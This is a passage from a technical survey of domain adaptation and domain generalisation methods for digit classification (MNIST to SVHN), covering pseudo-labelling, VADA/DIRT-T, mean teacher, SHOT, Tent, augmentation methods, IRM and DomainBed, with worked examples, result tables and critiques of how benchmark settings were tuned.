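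Agreement between the two labelling classifiers is weak evidence that a label is correct if the classifiers are nearly identical. The loss therefore includes a penalty on the product of their first-layer weights, which encourages them to use different features. The method reached 52.8% accuracy on SVHN with this penalty and 49.7% without it. That gap is about as large as the standard deviation between runs that French and colleagues found for source-only networks, so it may be partly due to chance. Removing batch normalisation had a larger effect, lowering accuracy to 39.8%.

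During training, the accuracy of the pseudo-labels dropped quickly at first, while accuracy on the SVHN test images kept rising and eventually overtook it. Saito and colleagues think the drop occurred because errors were reinforced, since wrongly labelled images enter the training set while images without a pseudo-label have no influence. Part of the drop may have a less harmful cause, as a network also labels harder images when it grows more confident. Saito and colleagues attribute the rising test accuracy to features that already separated the house numbers well and to the many correct labels that remained.

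They also extend the error bound of Ben-David and colleagues to pseudo-labels. If every target image has a pseudo-label and a share ρ of these labels is wrong, then

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ′ + ρ

Here λ′ is the joint error measured with the pseudo-labels instead of the true ones. A developer can estimate λ′, unlike the original joint error, but cannot estimate ρ, the fraction of pseudo-labels that are wrong, without true labels for the target images. If 40% of the pseudo-labels are wrong, the bound cannot fall below 40%.

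### VADA and DIRT-T

Shu and colleagues use entropy minimisation in two stages. The first, called VADA (Virtual Adversarial Domain Adaptation), adds it to domain-adversarial training and minimises

L_y + w₁D + w₂V_S + w₃(V_T + H_T)

L_y is the usual label loss on MNIST, and D measures how well a domain classifier can separate the source and target features. H_T is the average entropy on target images. V_S and V_T are smoothness losses on the source and target images. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each part counts.

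The smoothness loss is necessary because a flexible network could be confident on every training image and still change its prediction abruptly right beside one. Its boundary would then cut through a dense region without raising the measured entropy. For each image x, virtual adversarial training searches for the small change r that alters the prediction most and penalises the difference:

V = average of max KL( h(x) ‖ h(x + r) ), over all r up to a fixed length

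The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(k) ln(p(k)/q(k)) measures how far one prediction is from another. If the network gives a 3 a probability of 0.9 and an 8 a probability of 0.1, and a tiny change to the pixels shifts these to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.23. The divergence is 0 if the prediction stays the same.

The second stage, DIRT-T (Decision-boundary Iterative Refinement Training with a Teacher), starts from the VADA network and drops the MNIST images. Shu and colleagues reason that a classifier that must serve both collections may not be the best one for house numbers. DIRT-T minimises

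w₃(V_T + H_T) + β KL( previous network ‖ new network )

where the divergence is an average over the target images. The previous network acts as a teacher: the new one may improve its boundaries but must keep most of its predictions close to the teacher's. After 5,000 training steps, the new network becomes the teacher for the next round. The constraint applies to predictions because a small change in the weights can sometimes change the predictions a great deal.

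The table shows how each part contributed, in per cent accuracy with instance-normalised input.

| Training | MNIST to SVHN | SVHN to MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 40.9 | 82.4 |
| Domain-adversarial | 60.6 | 68.3 |
| Also low entropy on the target | 66.8 | 83.1 |
| Also smoothness losses (VADA) | 73.3 | 94.5 |
| Then DIRT-T | 76.5 | 99.4 |

Adversarial matching had lowered accuracy on the transfer from SVHN to MNIST, and the cluster-based losses raised it above its original level. MNIST digits form well-separated groups, so the cluster assumption suits them. SVHN's house numbers vary more, which may explain why the same losses improved accuracy less on SVHN.

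The cluster-based losses also made strong matching less harmful. When Shu and colleagues moved the domain classifier one convolutional layer deeper than usual, accuracy on SVHN was 40.0% with adversarial training alone and 61.5% with VADA. The benefit was much smaller when they moved it another layer deeper, with accuracies of 33.8% and 37.1%.

The teacher constraint helped keep DIRT-T stable. Without it, the network sometimes moved far from its earlier predictions during training from SVHN to MNIST, and accuracy dropped sharply when it did. On a harder transfer between two collections of object photographs, accuracy began to fall immediately.

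Without instance normalisation, VADA reached only 47.5% on SVHN and DIRT-T 54.5%. Shu and colleagues had to drop the entropy loss from the first stage in this setting because it quickly produced a degenerate solution. Training on MNIST alone gave only 27.9% accuracy on SVHN, so the network's early predictions were evidently too inaccurate for a loss that makes them more confident.

### The mean teacher

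French and colleagues also use a teacher, but theirs changes at every step. They adapted the mean teacher, a method for collections in which only some images have labels. It uses two networks of the same design. Gradient descent trains the student, while the teacher's weights t are a moving average of the student's weights s:

t ← 0.99t + 0.01s

After 69 updates, the earlier weights still make up half of the teacher. The averaging smooths out the student's short-term fluctuations.

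The student trains on labelled MNIST digits with cross-entropy loss. The student and teacher also both classify each house-number image, with different random shifts, noise and dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of a network. The consistency loss is the mean squared difference between their probabilities for the ten classes. If the teacher assigns probabilities of 0.97 to 3 and 0.03 to 8, and the student assigns 0.60 and 0.40, the loss is (0.37² + 0.37²)/10 = 0.027. Minimising this loss trains the student to give the same answer when the image changes slightly.

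Source and target images pass through the network in separate batches, so batch normalisation uses separate means and standard deviations for the two datasets. To exclude unreliable predictions, the consistency loss ignores any SVHN image for which the teacher's highest class probability is below a confidence threshold of 0.968.

The confidence threshold greatly improved accuracy on hard transfers. From synthetic printed digits to SVHN, the mean teacher's accuracy was 15.9% without it and 96.5% with it. From MNIST to SVHN, accuracy rose from 14.0% to 34.2%. Confident predictions can still be wrong, but French and colleagues expect them to be right more often than less confident ones, so the student should learn from a larger share of correct labels.

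### The collapse to "1"

With the threshold alone, training from MNIST to SVHN was still unstable. The error on the SVHN test images fell at first, then rose to a high level before training ended. To find the cause, French and colleagues recorded the predictions for the SVHN images after every pass through the data. As the error rose, the network came to label most house numbers as "1".

French and colleagues suspect that the consistency loss reinforced "1" more often than any other answer because 1 is the most common digit in SVHN. Each additional house number classified as "1" would have strengthened the trend. In the end, the network was separating MNIST images from SVHN images instead of telling the digits apart.

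A network can satisfy both losses without learning to read house numbers. Suppose it classifies a digit normally when the image's margin is black and answers "1" otherwise. Its label loss on MNIST is then low. On SVHN, the student and teacher both confidently predict "1" for every image, so the consistency loss is zero and every image passes the threshold. Entropy minimisation would not prevent this, because confident predictions already have low entropy. Accuracy on SVHN would be about 20%.

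French and colleagues prevented the collapse with a class-balance loss. For each batch of house numbers, the program averages the predicted probabilities of each digit. If m(k) is the average for digit k, the loss compares it with an equal share of 0.1:

B = −(1/10) Σ [ 0.1 ln m(k) + 0.9 ln(1 − m(k)) ]

B has its lowest value, 0.325, when all ten averages are 0.1. If the network gives 91% of the probability to "1" and 1% to each other digit, B is 0.640. A perfect classifier would predict the digits in their true SVHN proportions, which are unequal, and B would be 0.334. The loss therefore penalises a collapse onto one digit heavily but hardly penalises the correct solution.

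On a target with a much stronger class imbalance, the correct solution would also have a high class-balance loss, and French and colleagues expect the method to do worse there. Like adversarial matching, the loss can't detect when the labels of two equally common digits are swapped. The 14.0% for training without a confidence threshold already includes this loss.

### General and fitted augmentation

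With the threshold, the class-balance loss, and random shifts and affine distortions, the mean teacher scored 37.5% on SVHN, only nine points above the source-only model with the same image changes. With the intensity changes fitted to SVHN, which had raised the source-only score to 62.0%, the mean teacher scored 97.0%, with a standard deviation of less than 0.1 points over five runs. A network trained on labelled SVHN images with the same changes scored 97.2%.

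The intensity changes make the MNIST digits similar enough to the house numbers that most of the classifier's first predictions are right. The consistency loss then spreads these predicted labels to similar house numbers. French and colleagues draw the same conclusion and recommend aligning the two collections first. Applying the intensity changes to the MNIST digits alone gave good results, and applying them to the house numbers as well improved the results only slightly.

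Their results from synthetic printed digits fit this account. A model trained only on these digits already scored 87.2%, and the mean teacher reached 97.1% without any changes fitted to SVHN beyond those already in the synthetic digits.

### Virtual mixup

Mao, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Virtual Mixup Training for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, extend VADA and DIRT-T to the space between images. Virtual adversarial training only makes predictions stable very close to each training image. Virtual mixup blends two images pixel by pixel and asks for a correspondingly blended prediction:

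x̃ = a xᵢ + (1 − a) xⱼ

ỹ = a f(xᵢ) + (1 − a) f(xⱼ)

The number a is random and lies between 0 and 1, and f is the current network. If a is 0.7 and the network assigns almost all probability to 3 for one image and to 8 for the other, it should give the blend a probability of about 0.7 of being a 3. The loss is the divergence between ỹ and the network's prediction for the blend x̃. The method needs no true labels, so it works on unlabelled house numbers. It discourages abrupt changes in the predictions between the two images, which keeps the decision boundary away from both.

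Mao and colleagues blend the class scores before the softmax function turns them into probabilities, because most of a confident network's probabilities are almost zero and blending them gives little information. Without instance normalisation, blending probabilities averaged 74.4% accuracy on SVHN over ten runs, two of which ended below 20%. Blending scores was much more stable, averaging 88.1% with a range from 76.6% to 95.9%.

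With instance normalisation, virtual mixup followed by DIRT-T averaged 95.1%, and all ten runs lay between 92.8% and 96.0%. A network of the same design trained on labelled house numbers scored 96.5%.

The table compares the source-only and adapted accuracy on SVHN for the main methods, in per cent.

| Method and input | Source-only | Adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Tri-training | 34.9 | 52.8 |
| DIRT-T | 27.9 | 54.5 |
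| DIRT-T, normalised | 40.9 | 76.5 |
| Mean teacher, general changes | 28.7 | 37.5 |
| Mean teacher, fitted changes | 62.0 | 97.0 |
| Virtual mixup and DIRT-T | 27.9 | 88.1 |
| Virtual mixup and DIRT-T, normalised | 40.9 | 95.1 |

For each method with two rows, higher source-only accuracy led to higher final accuracy. Other factors also matter, because the same source-only accuracy of 27.9% led to 54.5% with one method and 88.1% with another. Virtual mixup also includes adversarial matching, which improves the predictions while the cluster-based losses act on them.

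### Settings chosen with target labels

A developer without labelled SVHN images could not have reproduced all these scores, because Saito et al., Shu et al. and Mao et al. each used 1,000 of them to choose their settings. At an accuracy near 85%, a sample of this size has a margin of error of about ±2 points, which is small enough to identify a clearly better setting.

In virtual mixup, using target labels to choose a single setting, the weight w₃ on the target losses, made a difference of about ten points. This was one of four settings that Mao and colleagues tuned, and they allowed seven values for it. With normalised input, a weight of 0.06 gave the reported 95.1%, while 0.01 gave 84.7%.

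The lower score, 76.5%, is probably closer to what a developer without target labels could expect. Shu and colleagues obtained it with normalised input and the default values they recommend for someone who knows little about the shift, including a weight of 0.01. However, they made this recommendation after experiments on the same datasets, and both groups used target labels to choose how long to train, so neither 76.5% nor 84.7% is completely independent of those labels.

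French and colleagues trained without SVHN labels, but they used other information about SVHN. They could fit the intensity changes to SVHN only because they could read the digits and recognise which differences are harmless. They also first noticed the collapse from the error on the SVHN test set, which requires labels. They could have found it without labels by counting how often the classifier predicted each digit.

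One proposed rule for choosing when to stop training needs no labels. It selects the version of the network whose predictions pass the confidence threshold on the largest share of SVHN images. A network that confidently answers "1" for every image would also get the highest possible score, so the rule is safe only if something else prevents this kind of collapse.

Some collapses show up as low accuracy on the source data. In one set of ten runs by Mao and colleagues, nine networks scored at least 95% on MNIST partway through training, while the tenth scored 10.4%. That network ended at 15.6% on SVHN, and they point out that a developer could discard it early. Checking MNIST accuracy would not catch a network that still classifies MNIST correctly but predicts "1" for every SVHN image.

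A fair test would use the SVHN labels only for the final scoring. Researchers would fix the method, its settings, the changes made to the images and the stopping rule beforehand, or choose them by a written rule that uses only labelled source images and unlabelled target images. They could also tune on other transfers, such as MNIST to MNIST-M, as long as that tuning did not involve SVHN. They would then run the method several times, score each run once, and include collapsed runs in the average.

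If a project has 1,000 labelled target images, the comparison should include a network that also trains on them, since the project can use the labels for training as well as for choosing the network's settings. Without target labels, choosing a model remains a serious problem, as it was in the medical comparison by Xiong and colleagues.

### Adapting without the source images

The methods so far need the source images during adaptation, at least in their first stage. These images are not always available. For example, a hospital may be willing to share a trained classifier but not its patients' scans. *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?* (Liang, Hu and Feng, 2020) introduces SHOT (Source Hypothesis Transfer) for this case, which needs only the trained network and the unlabelled target images.

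SHOT freezes the last layers, which turn features into class probabilities, and trains the feature extractor on the target images. The frozen layers preserve some information about what the source features looked like. The extractor has to produce target features that those layers can classify confidently.

The classifier could again reach low entropy by giving every image the same label. SHOT therefore adds a diversity term, Σ m(k) ln m(k), where m(k) is the average predicted probability of class k over the target images. The table shows both terms for some possible sets of predictions with ten digits.

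| Predictions on the target | Mean entropy | Diversity term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1" for every image, with certainty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal probabilities for every image | 2.30 | −2.30 | 0 |
| Certain, with equally common digits | 0 | −2.30 | −2.30 |
| Certain, with the digit frequencies of SVHN | 0 | −2.22 | −2.22 |

Training minimises the sum, so it favours predictions that are certain for each image and varied across the collection. Like the class-balance loss, the diversity term slightly favours equal class frequencies even when the true frequencies differ.

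SHOT also uses pseudo-labels, but it assigns them using class centroids instead of taking them directly from the classifier. Each class's centroid is initially the average of the target images' features, weighted by their predicted probabilities for that class. Each image gets the label of the centroid closest in direction to its features. SHOT then recomputes the centroids with these labels and assigns the labels once more. An 8 that the classifier narrowly mistakes for a 3 can get the right label this way if its features lie among those of the other 8s.

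Liang and colleagues tested the parts separately on VisDA and on Office-Home, which has 65 classes of everyday objects in four styles, such as clip art and product photographs. Accuracies are in per cent, and those for Office-Home are averages over twelve transfers.

| Training on the target | Office-Home | VisDA |
|---|---|---|
| None (source-only) | 60.2 | 46.6 |
| Low entropy | 55.5 | 63.3 |
| Low entropy and diversity | 70.5 | 80.4 |
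| Also pseudo-labels from centroids | 71.8 | 82.9 |

On Office-Home, entropy minimisation alone made the classifier less accurate than no adaptation, but adding the diversity term made it ten points more accurate than no adaptation. On VisDA, adaptation raised average accuracy by 36 points but lowered accuracy on cars from 67.6% to 57.3%.

SHOT raised an SVHN-trained network's accuracy on MNIST from 70.2% to 98.9% without using any SVHN images during adaptation. Its digit experiments did not include the harder transfer from MNIST to SVHN. Since SHOT also relies on the source network's initial predictions, its success on MNIST is weak evidence that it would work on SVHN.

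### Adapting during use

Adaptive batch normalisation is a smaller adjustment that changes none of the trained weights. A network with batch normalisation normally stores the mean and standard deviation of each feature in the source images and uses them after training. The adaptive version replaces them with values computed from target images. French and colleagues describe this method as a forerunner of their separate batches.

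For example, suppose a feature has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20 on the source, but a mean of 150 and a standard deviation of 40 on the target. With the source statistics, a value of 190 in a target image becomes (190 − 50)/20 = 7, far outside the range the next layer usually receives. With the target statistics, it becomes (190 − 150)/40 = 1. Using the target statistics corrects a shift that moves and stretches a feature's values in the same way for all images, such as a change of lighting.

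It can also remove useful information if the class frequencies change. Suppose a feature has the value 10 for every 1 and 0 for all other digits. If a tenth of the images in a batch are 1s, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 3, so a 1 gets the normalised value 3. If half are 1s, the mean and standard deviation are both 5, so a 1 gets the value 1. If all are 1s, the mean is 10, every image gets 0, and the feature no longer indicates the digit.

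Tent, which adapts a classifier while it is in use, adds entropy minimisation to this adjustment. It normalises each arriving batch with the batch's own statistics, then takes a gradient step that lowers the average entropy of the predictions. The step changes only the factor and offset that the network applies to each feature after normalising, and leaves the filters fixed. Tent needs no source images and can follow gradual changes, such as fog that thickens over an hour.

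Tent changes only the factors and offsets, which makes it harder for the network to forget what it learned, but Tent's loss has no diversity term. The network can therefore reach the lowest possible entropy by confidently giving every image in a batch the same answer, as in the collapse to "1". The Office-Home result shows that minimising entropy alone can reduce accuracy. However, that result comes from SHOT, which retrains the whole extractor over many passes, so it does not show how often Tent would fail.

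The order of the images also matters, because a camera passing houses with similar numbers may supply batches dominated by one or two digits. The batch statistics are then misleading, and each update carries its errors into the next batch. Larger and more varied batches reduce this risk, as does periodically restoring the original weights. A developer can also track how often each digit is predicted to look for signs of a collapse, although this check would again miss swapped labels.

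## Training for shifts that have not been seen

All the adaptation methods, including those that adapt the model during use, need images from the target domain. Single-source domain generalisation trains a model without them, and most digit experiments on it use the same test.

### The single-source digit benchmark

Researchers train the network on 10,000 MNIST digits, usually the first 10,000, and then test it without further changes on SVHN, MNIST-M, USPS and the synthetic printed digits that Ganin and Lempitsky generated. The network is usually a version of LeNet with two convolutional layers, and the images are usually 32×32 pixels in colour. Both the network and the training set are much smaller than in most adaptation experiments, so the scores are not directly comparable with scores from those experiments.

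In *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained the source-only model five times. Its accuracy averaged 98.4% on MNIST and 33.4% on SVHN, where the standard deviation was 5.3 points.

This benchmark uses no target images in training, but its four target datasets have been the same since 2018, so anyone designing a new method knows it will have to classify house numbers.

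### Adversarial augmentation

Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, train a network for the worst distribution near the source. They want the weights θ that minimise

max over P of { average loss of θ on P − γ D(P, P₀) }

where P₀ is the source and D(P, P₀) measures how far P is from it. The number γ sets the price of distance. With a low γ, the worst distribution can be far from MNIST.

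The distance compares images by their features, the outputs g(x) of the network's last hidden layer, instead of their pixels. Volpi and colleagues assume that images with similar features have similar meanings, so a digit's pixels may change a lot while the distance stays small. The distance between images with different labels is infinite, so every altered image keeps its label.

Nobody can search through all distributions, but the problem can be split up by image. For a digit x₀ with the label y, the program looks for the image x that maximises

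loss(x, y) − (γ/2) ‖g(x) − g(x₀)‖²

Training then goes as follows:

1. Train the network for a while on the current collection of images.
2. Draw images from the collection. Change the pixels of each one by several gradient steps that raise the expression above, with the network's weights fixed.
3. Add the altered images to the collection with their old labels.
4. Repeat these steps several times, then train on the whole collection.

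A later round can start from images that an earlier round altered, so the new digits can drift further from MNIST each time.

A network with one feature z shows the effect of γ. Suppose it assigns the correct class probability S(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and a digit starts at z = 1, where this probability is 0.73. With γ = 1, the search stops at z = 0.66, where the probability is 0.66. With γ = 0.2, it continues to z = −3.9, where the probability is 0.02. The first image is slightly harder than the original, while the network confidently misclassifies the second. Training on the second image helps only if it still shows the same digit.

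The right γ depends on the unknown target. Volpi and colleagues therefore train several networks with different values of γ and, for each test image, use the network with the highest softmax probability. This is a heuristic, and a network's confidence can be misleading under shift.

The method scores 35.5% on SVHN in the table by Xu and colleagues, only two points above their source-only model. The two-pixel classifier suggests why the gain is small. Training leaves its weight on the background pixel b near the random starting value, and the gradient of the loss with respect to b is proportional to that weight. The search therefore mainly changes the centre pixel c, darkening the stroke of a 1 until the image looks like a 0 on black. It is unlikely to make the background white, which is the change most needed in the training data. Real networks can respond to a background in more ways, but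 the search still favours changes to which the current network is sensitive.

### Random convolutions

Xu and colleagues alter training images at random rather than searching for difficult ones. They pass each image through a convolution, drawing new random weights each time. They reason that two places with similar texture in the original will also look similar to each other afterwards. Shapes larger than the filter therefore survive, while colours and fine texture change.

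For each image, the program picks a filter size k from 1, 3, 5 and 7. It then draws weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/(3k²), and computes three new colour channels, each from all three old ones. The variance keeps the output values in about the same range as the input. In one version of the method, half of the images stay as they were. In another, the program blends the original I with the convolved image I′:

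αI + (1 − α)I′, with α drawn evenly between 0 and 1

Each image goes through this process three times. The loss combines the usual cross-entropy on one version with a consistency term, which measures how far the three predictions are from their average.

With k = 1, each new channel of an MNIST digit is the old grey value multiplied by t, the sum of three random weights, because the three channels of a grey image are equal. Each weight has variance 1/3, so t has mean 0 and variance 1. If black is −1 and white is 1, a white stroke on black becomes a stroke of value t on a background of value −t. Half of the time t is negative, and the digit is darker than its background in that channel. About a fifth of the time t lies between −0.25 and 0.25, and the digit is faint.

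Random convolutions produce negatives and low-contrast images, the same kinds of change that French and colleagues had fitted to SVHN by hand. When Xu and colleagues applied filters of size 1 to only 10% of the images, average accuracy on the four targets rose from about 53.5% to 69.2%. Larger filters and the consistency loss raised accuracy further.

The same paper also reports results for simpler changes. Randomly varying brightness, contrast and saturation gave 39.6% accuracy on SVHN. A fixed band-pass filter, which responds to differences between neighbouring pixels and suppresses uniform areas, gave 48.3%. These results agree with the earlier diagnosis that absolute brightness causes much of the failure.

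However, Xu and colleagues chose the share of unaltered images, the filter sizes and the weight of the consistency loss by average accuracy on the four target datasets. These included SVHN, so labelled house numbers influenced the choice of training settings, although the network did not train on them.

### Scores from 2018 to 2026

Later methods mostly vary the training digits or their features in other ways. *StyDeSty* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) trains one module to restyle the digits so that they are harder to classify, and another to undo the restyling inside the network. *Single Domain Generalization with Model-aware Parametric Batch-wise Mixup* (Heidari and Guo, 2025) uses learned weights to combine the features of five training images. *Single Domain Generalization with Adversarial Memory* (Yan, Heidari and Guo, 2025) stores altered feature vectors and represents every new image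 partly as a mixture of them.

Cho and Chunara (2025), in *Dealing with the Evil Twins*, return to ordinary random augmentation, which picks transformations without a search. They argue that it underperforms because a network partly forgets one kind of change while it learns another. To test this, they trained a network on MNIST digits rotated by 45° and then on digits at a different angle. Accuracy on the first set fell from 98.7% to 25.2% as the difference between the angles grew to 90°. Their remedy is to save the network's weights at intervals and then average the 80% of weights that have changed most with their saved values.

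*Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization* (Heidari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the most recent method, which makes five altered versions of MNIST. A second network summarises what the images in a batch have in common and uses the summary to rescale the classifier's features.

The table gives accuracies in per cent. It also includes progressive random convolutions, which stack random convolutions several times, and meta-causal learning, which simulates a shift, analyses its causes and tries to remove them.

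| Method | Year | SVHN | Average of the four targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only, usual quoted score | – | 27.8 | 49.3 |
| Source-only, Xu and colleagues | 2020 | 33.4 | 53.5 |
| Adversarial augmentation | 2018 | 35.5 | 54.6 |
| Random convolutions | 2020 | 62.1 | 74.6 |
| Meta-causal learning | 2023 | 69.9 | 78.8 |
| Progressive random convolutions | 2023 | 69.7 | 81.4 |
| Liu and colleagues | 2024 | 67.5 | 78.8 |
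| Random augmentation, Cho and Chunara | 2025 | 57.8 | 71.8 |
| The same with averaged weights | 2025 | 63.9 | 78.9 |
| Yan and colleagues | 2025 | 70.2 | 80.5 |
| Heidari and Guo | 2025 | 70.9 | 81.3 |
| Heidari and colleagues | 2026 | 70.1 | 82.7 |

Accuracy on SVHN has more than doubled since the first source-only models, but it has barely changed since 2023. The three most recent methods differ by less than a point, which is about their standard deviation between runs. They remain more than 20 points below networks trained on labelled house numbers, although some of that gap may come from the small network they use.

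The set-ups differ. The last three methods use LeNet, 32×32 colour images and the first 10,000 MNIST digits. Liu and colleagues use the same kind of network and image size but describe a training set of 60,000 digits. The 62.1% for random convolutions may come from a version that adds ordinary augmentations, which Xu and colleagues found improved scores on the digit targets.

The usual baseline of 27.8% is also less reliable than its frequent use suggests. Liu and colleagues report the same four source-only scores as Cho and Chunara, to two decimal places, so at least one of the two papers must have copied them from earlier work. If the baseline were the 33.4% that Xu and colleagues report, every gain would be 5.6 points smaller.

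Results from tests that remove single parts of a method need especially careful reading. In the table by Yan and colleagues, the row without adversarial features lists an average of 77.7%, but its four scores average 76.5%. Three of those scores and the printed average also appear in a row for a different method by Heidari and Guo.

The 2026 method may not fit the strictest reading of the benchmark either. Its prediction formula includes a summary of the whole batch, so if the test batch consists of house numbers, the network uses unlabelled target images, much as adaptive batch normalisation does.

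### A general principle or a good guess

Random augmentation alone accounts for 30 of the 43 points between the usual baseline and the best score on SVHN, so most of the improvement doesn't need an elaborate method. The method's complexity matters less than whether its augmentations include the differences between MNIST and house numbers.

Heidari and colleagues describe this as a lottery in which a network does well on targets that happen to resemble its augmented training images and badly on others. Their own changes to the digits include inverting the brightness and altering the contrast, position and scale. These are sensible choices for someone who knows nothing about the target, but they also describe fairly well how SVHN differs from MNIST.

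The same augmentation can help one target and hurt another. When Cho and Chunara also trained on the photographs of PACS, random augmentation raised accuracy on sketches from 42.0% to 57.5% but lowered it on art from 54.4% to 49.1%. Its average gain over the three targets was three percentage points, compared with more than 22 on digits.

On DomainNet, a harder collection with 345 classes, Heidari and colleagues trained on photographs and tested on five other styles. Their method averaged 28.3% accuracy but reached only 7.1% on quick drawings. Simply blending pairs of training images averaged 24.0%. If the digit methods had found a general way to ignore appearance, one would expect a larger difference between the two averages.

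The choice of settings adds to the doubt. Heidari and colleagues show how accuracy on the synthetic digits changes with four settings, and their main experiments use the values that did best there. Ganin and Lempitsky made these digits to resemble SVHN, so tuning on them is close to tuning on SVHN. Heidari and Guo present a similar analysis on USPS, and the best values again match the ones they used. Neither paper says that its settings were chosen this way, but the published comparisons cannot rule it out.

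### Validation with artificial shifts

A developer with no target images still has to choose between methods and settings. Accuracy on held-out MNIST digits is a poor guide, since almost every candidate scores near 99%. *Crafting Distribution Shifts for Validation and Training in Single Source Domain Generalization* (Efthymiadis, Tolias and Chum, 2024) uses altered copies of the held-out images instead. It takes all 76 augmentations from a public software library, which sorts them into ten groups. Each held-out image is copied ten times, and each copy receives a random augmentation from a different group, so the new validation set is ten times as large as the original.

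This works only if the network has not trained on the same changes. Efthymiadis and colleagues found that the score was too optimistic for methods that had trained on them. So they split the ten groups in half, train with one half and validate with the other, then swap the halves and average the results. After choosing a method and its settings, they train the final network with all the augmentations.

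The experiments covered more than 4,500 models in seven combinations of dataset and network. Models chosen with altered images reached on average more than 98% of the test accuracy of models chosen with target labels. Using altered images to select a method raised test accuracy by 15.4% in relative terms compared with ordinary validation. For the learning rate, the gain was only 1.6%, as one might expect, because a good learning rate also helps on the source.

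In one comparison of published methods, ordinary validation results had a weak negative correlation with test accuracy. Most of the methods appeared no better than the baseline in validation, so a developer who relied on it would never have used them.

The method that this validation selected on digits scored 67.8% on SVHN and 82.6% on average. It trains the network on augmented images and their edge maps, which are black-and-white drawings of where brightness changes sharply. An edge map looks much the same whether the digit is lighter or darker than its background, which removes one of the main differences between MNIST and SVHN. At test time, the network classifies both the image and its edge map, and the program combines the probabilities p and p′ as p^0.75 × p′^0.25.

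These results come from a fully automatic choice, so they are better evidence of what a developer could achieve than scores tuned on the targets. The method also helped on images other than digits. On tissue slides from two new hospitals, the version chosen by validation raised accuracy from 86.4% to 93.6%. On NICO++, which contains photographs of objects in different surroundings, the gain was only 3.5 points, from a baseline of 23.8%. Using a whole library avoids a hand-picked list, but success still depends partly on luck, because validation with artificial shifts is informative only if the real shift resembles some of them.

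### Training on several sources

With several training sources, or environments, a developer can look for rules that work in all of them. Ordinary training pools the images and minimises the average loss. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa, Koh and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2019, minimises the largest loss of any group:

min over f of max over g of R_g(f)

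Here R_g(f) is the average loss of the classifier f on group g. In practice, each group has a weight, which the program multiplies by e^(ηR_g) after every step, where η is a small positive number. The program then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Groups with a high loss therefore count more in the next step. As with importance weighting, the weights have little effect once a large network has almost no loss on any group. Sagawa and colleagues found that the method needed strong regularisation or early stopping to improve accuracy on the worst group.

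Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed in the same year, looks for features whose relation to the label is the same everywhere. Let Φ be the feature extractor and w the last layer:

minimise Σ R_e(w ∘ Φ), on condition that w is the best last layer for Φ in every environment e

If a feature predicts the label strongly in one environment and weakly in another, no single last layer is best in both. The condition then forces the extractor to drop the feature.

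This problem is hard to solve directly, because each environment has its own search for the best last layer. The practical version, IRMv1, multiplies the network's score f by a dummy number w and penalises any environment in which changing w away from 1 would lower the loss:

Σ [ R_e(f) + λ (dR_e(wf)/dw at w = 1)² ]

With MNIST as the only source, the condition is no help. Ordinary training already looks for the best last layer in the single environment.

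### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST so that a classifier trained in the ordinary way would learn to classify digits by colour instead of shape. They assigned digits from 0 to 4 to class 0 and digits from 5 to 9 to class 1, then flipped each label with a probability of 25%. They coloured each digit red or green according to the resulting label, but gave it the wrong colour with a probability of 10% in one training environment, 20% in the other and 90% at test time.

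The table compares a rule that uses only the colour with one that uses only the shape. The best score is the natural logarithm of the odds that the rule is right.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of colour (%) | 90 | 80 | 10 |
| Accuracy of shape (%) | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Best score for colour | 2.20 | 1.39 | −2.20 |
| Best score for shape | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

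If the two environments are equally large, colour is right for 85% of the pooled training images. When shape and colour disagree, colour is right with the probability

(0.85 × 0.25) / (0.85 × 0.25 + 0.15 × 0.75) = 0.65

The most accurate rule for the training data therefore predicts the label from colour alone. It is 85% accurate in training and 10% accurate at test time. This failure is structural, unlike the one on SVHN, because the best rule for the source data uses the spurious feature.

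An invariant rule, which uses only the digit's shape, scores 75% in all three environments. No rule that ignores colour can do better, because a quarter of the labels don't match the shape.

The IRMv1 penalty is higher for the colour rule than for the shape rule. Suppose the colour rule uses the best pooled score, ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73. The derivative is −0.087 in the first environment, where the rule should be more confident, and 0.087 in the second, where it should be less confident. The squares add up to 0.015. For the shape rule, both derivatives are 0. But the shape rule's cross-entropy loss is 0.28 higher, summed over the two environments, so it has the lower objective only if λ is above about 19. With a smaller λ, minimising the objective favours the colour rule, which IRMv1 was meant to avoid.

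In Arjovsky and colleagues' experiment, a network trained the ordinary way scored 17.1% on the test environment, and one trained with IRM scored 66.9%. A network that received the digits without colour scored 73.0%.

Group DRO doesn't solve the problem if its groups are the two environments, because the colour rule is still 80% accurate in its worse environment, compared with 75% for the shape rule. If the developer instead forms a group for every combination of colour and label, the colour rule gets every image wrong in two of the four groups, and the shape rule becomes the best choice. Forming these groups requires knowing in advance that colour is the spurious feature, and labelling it.

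### DomainBed and fair tuning

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tests whether such methods improve on ordinary training under equal conditions. Its test suite, DomainBed, has seven datasets, including Colored MNIST, rotated MNIST, PACS and camera-trap photographs, each divided into several environments. DomainBed trains on all but one environment, tests on the remaining one, and repeats this for every environment. All methods use the same networks and augmentations, and each gets the same number of random trials for choosing its settings.

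"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" argues that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, and compares three such rules. The first validates on held-out images from the training environments. The second leaves out one training environment at a time and validates on it. The third validates on labelled images from the test environment, which a developer would not have.

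Carefully tuned ordinary training matched the special methods, none of which beat its average over the datasets by more than a point. Efthymiadis and colleagues summarise the finding a little more narrowly, saying that ordinary training performs best when methods are tested on datasets they were not designed for.

Colored MNIST shows how much the choice of settings matters. The scores below are averages over its three environments, in per cent.

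| Images used to choose the settings | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Training environments | 51.5 | 52.0 |
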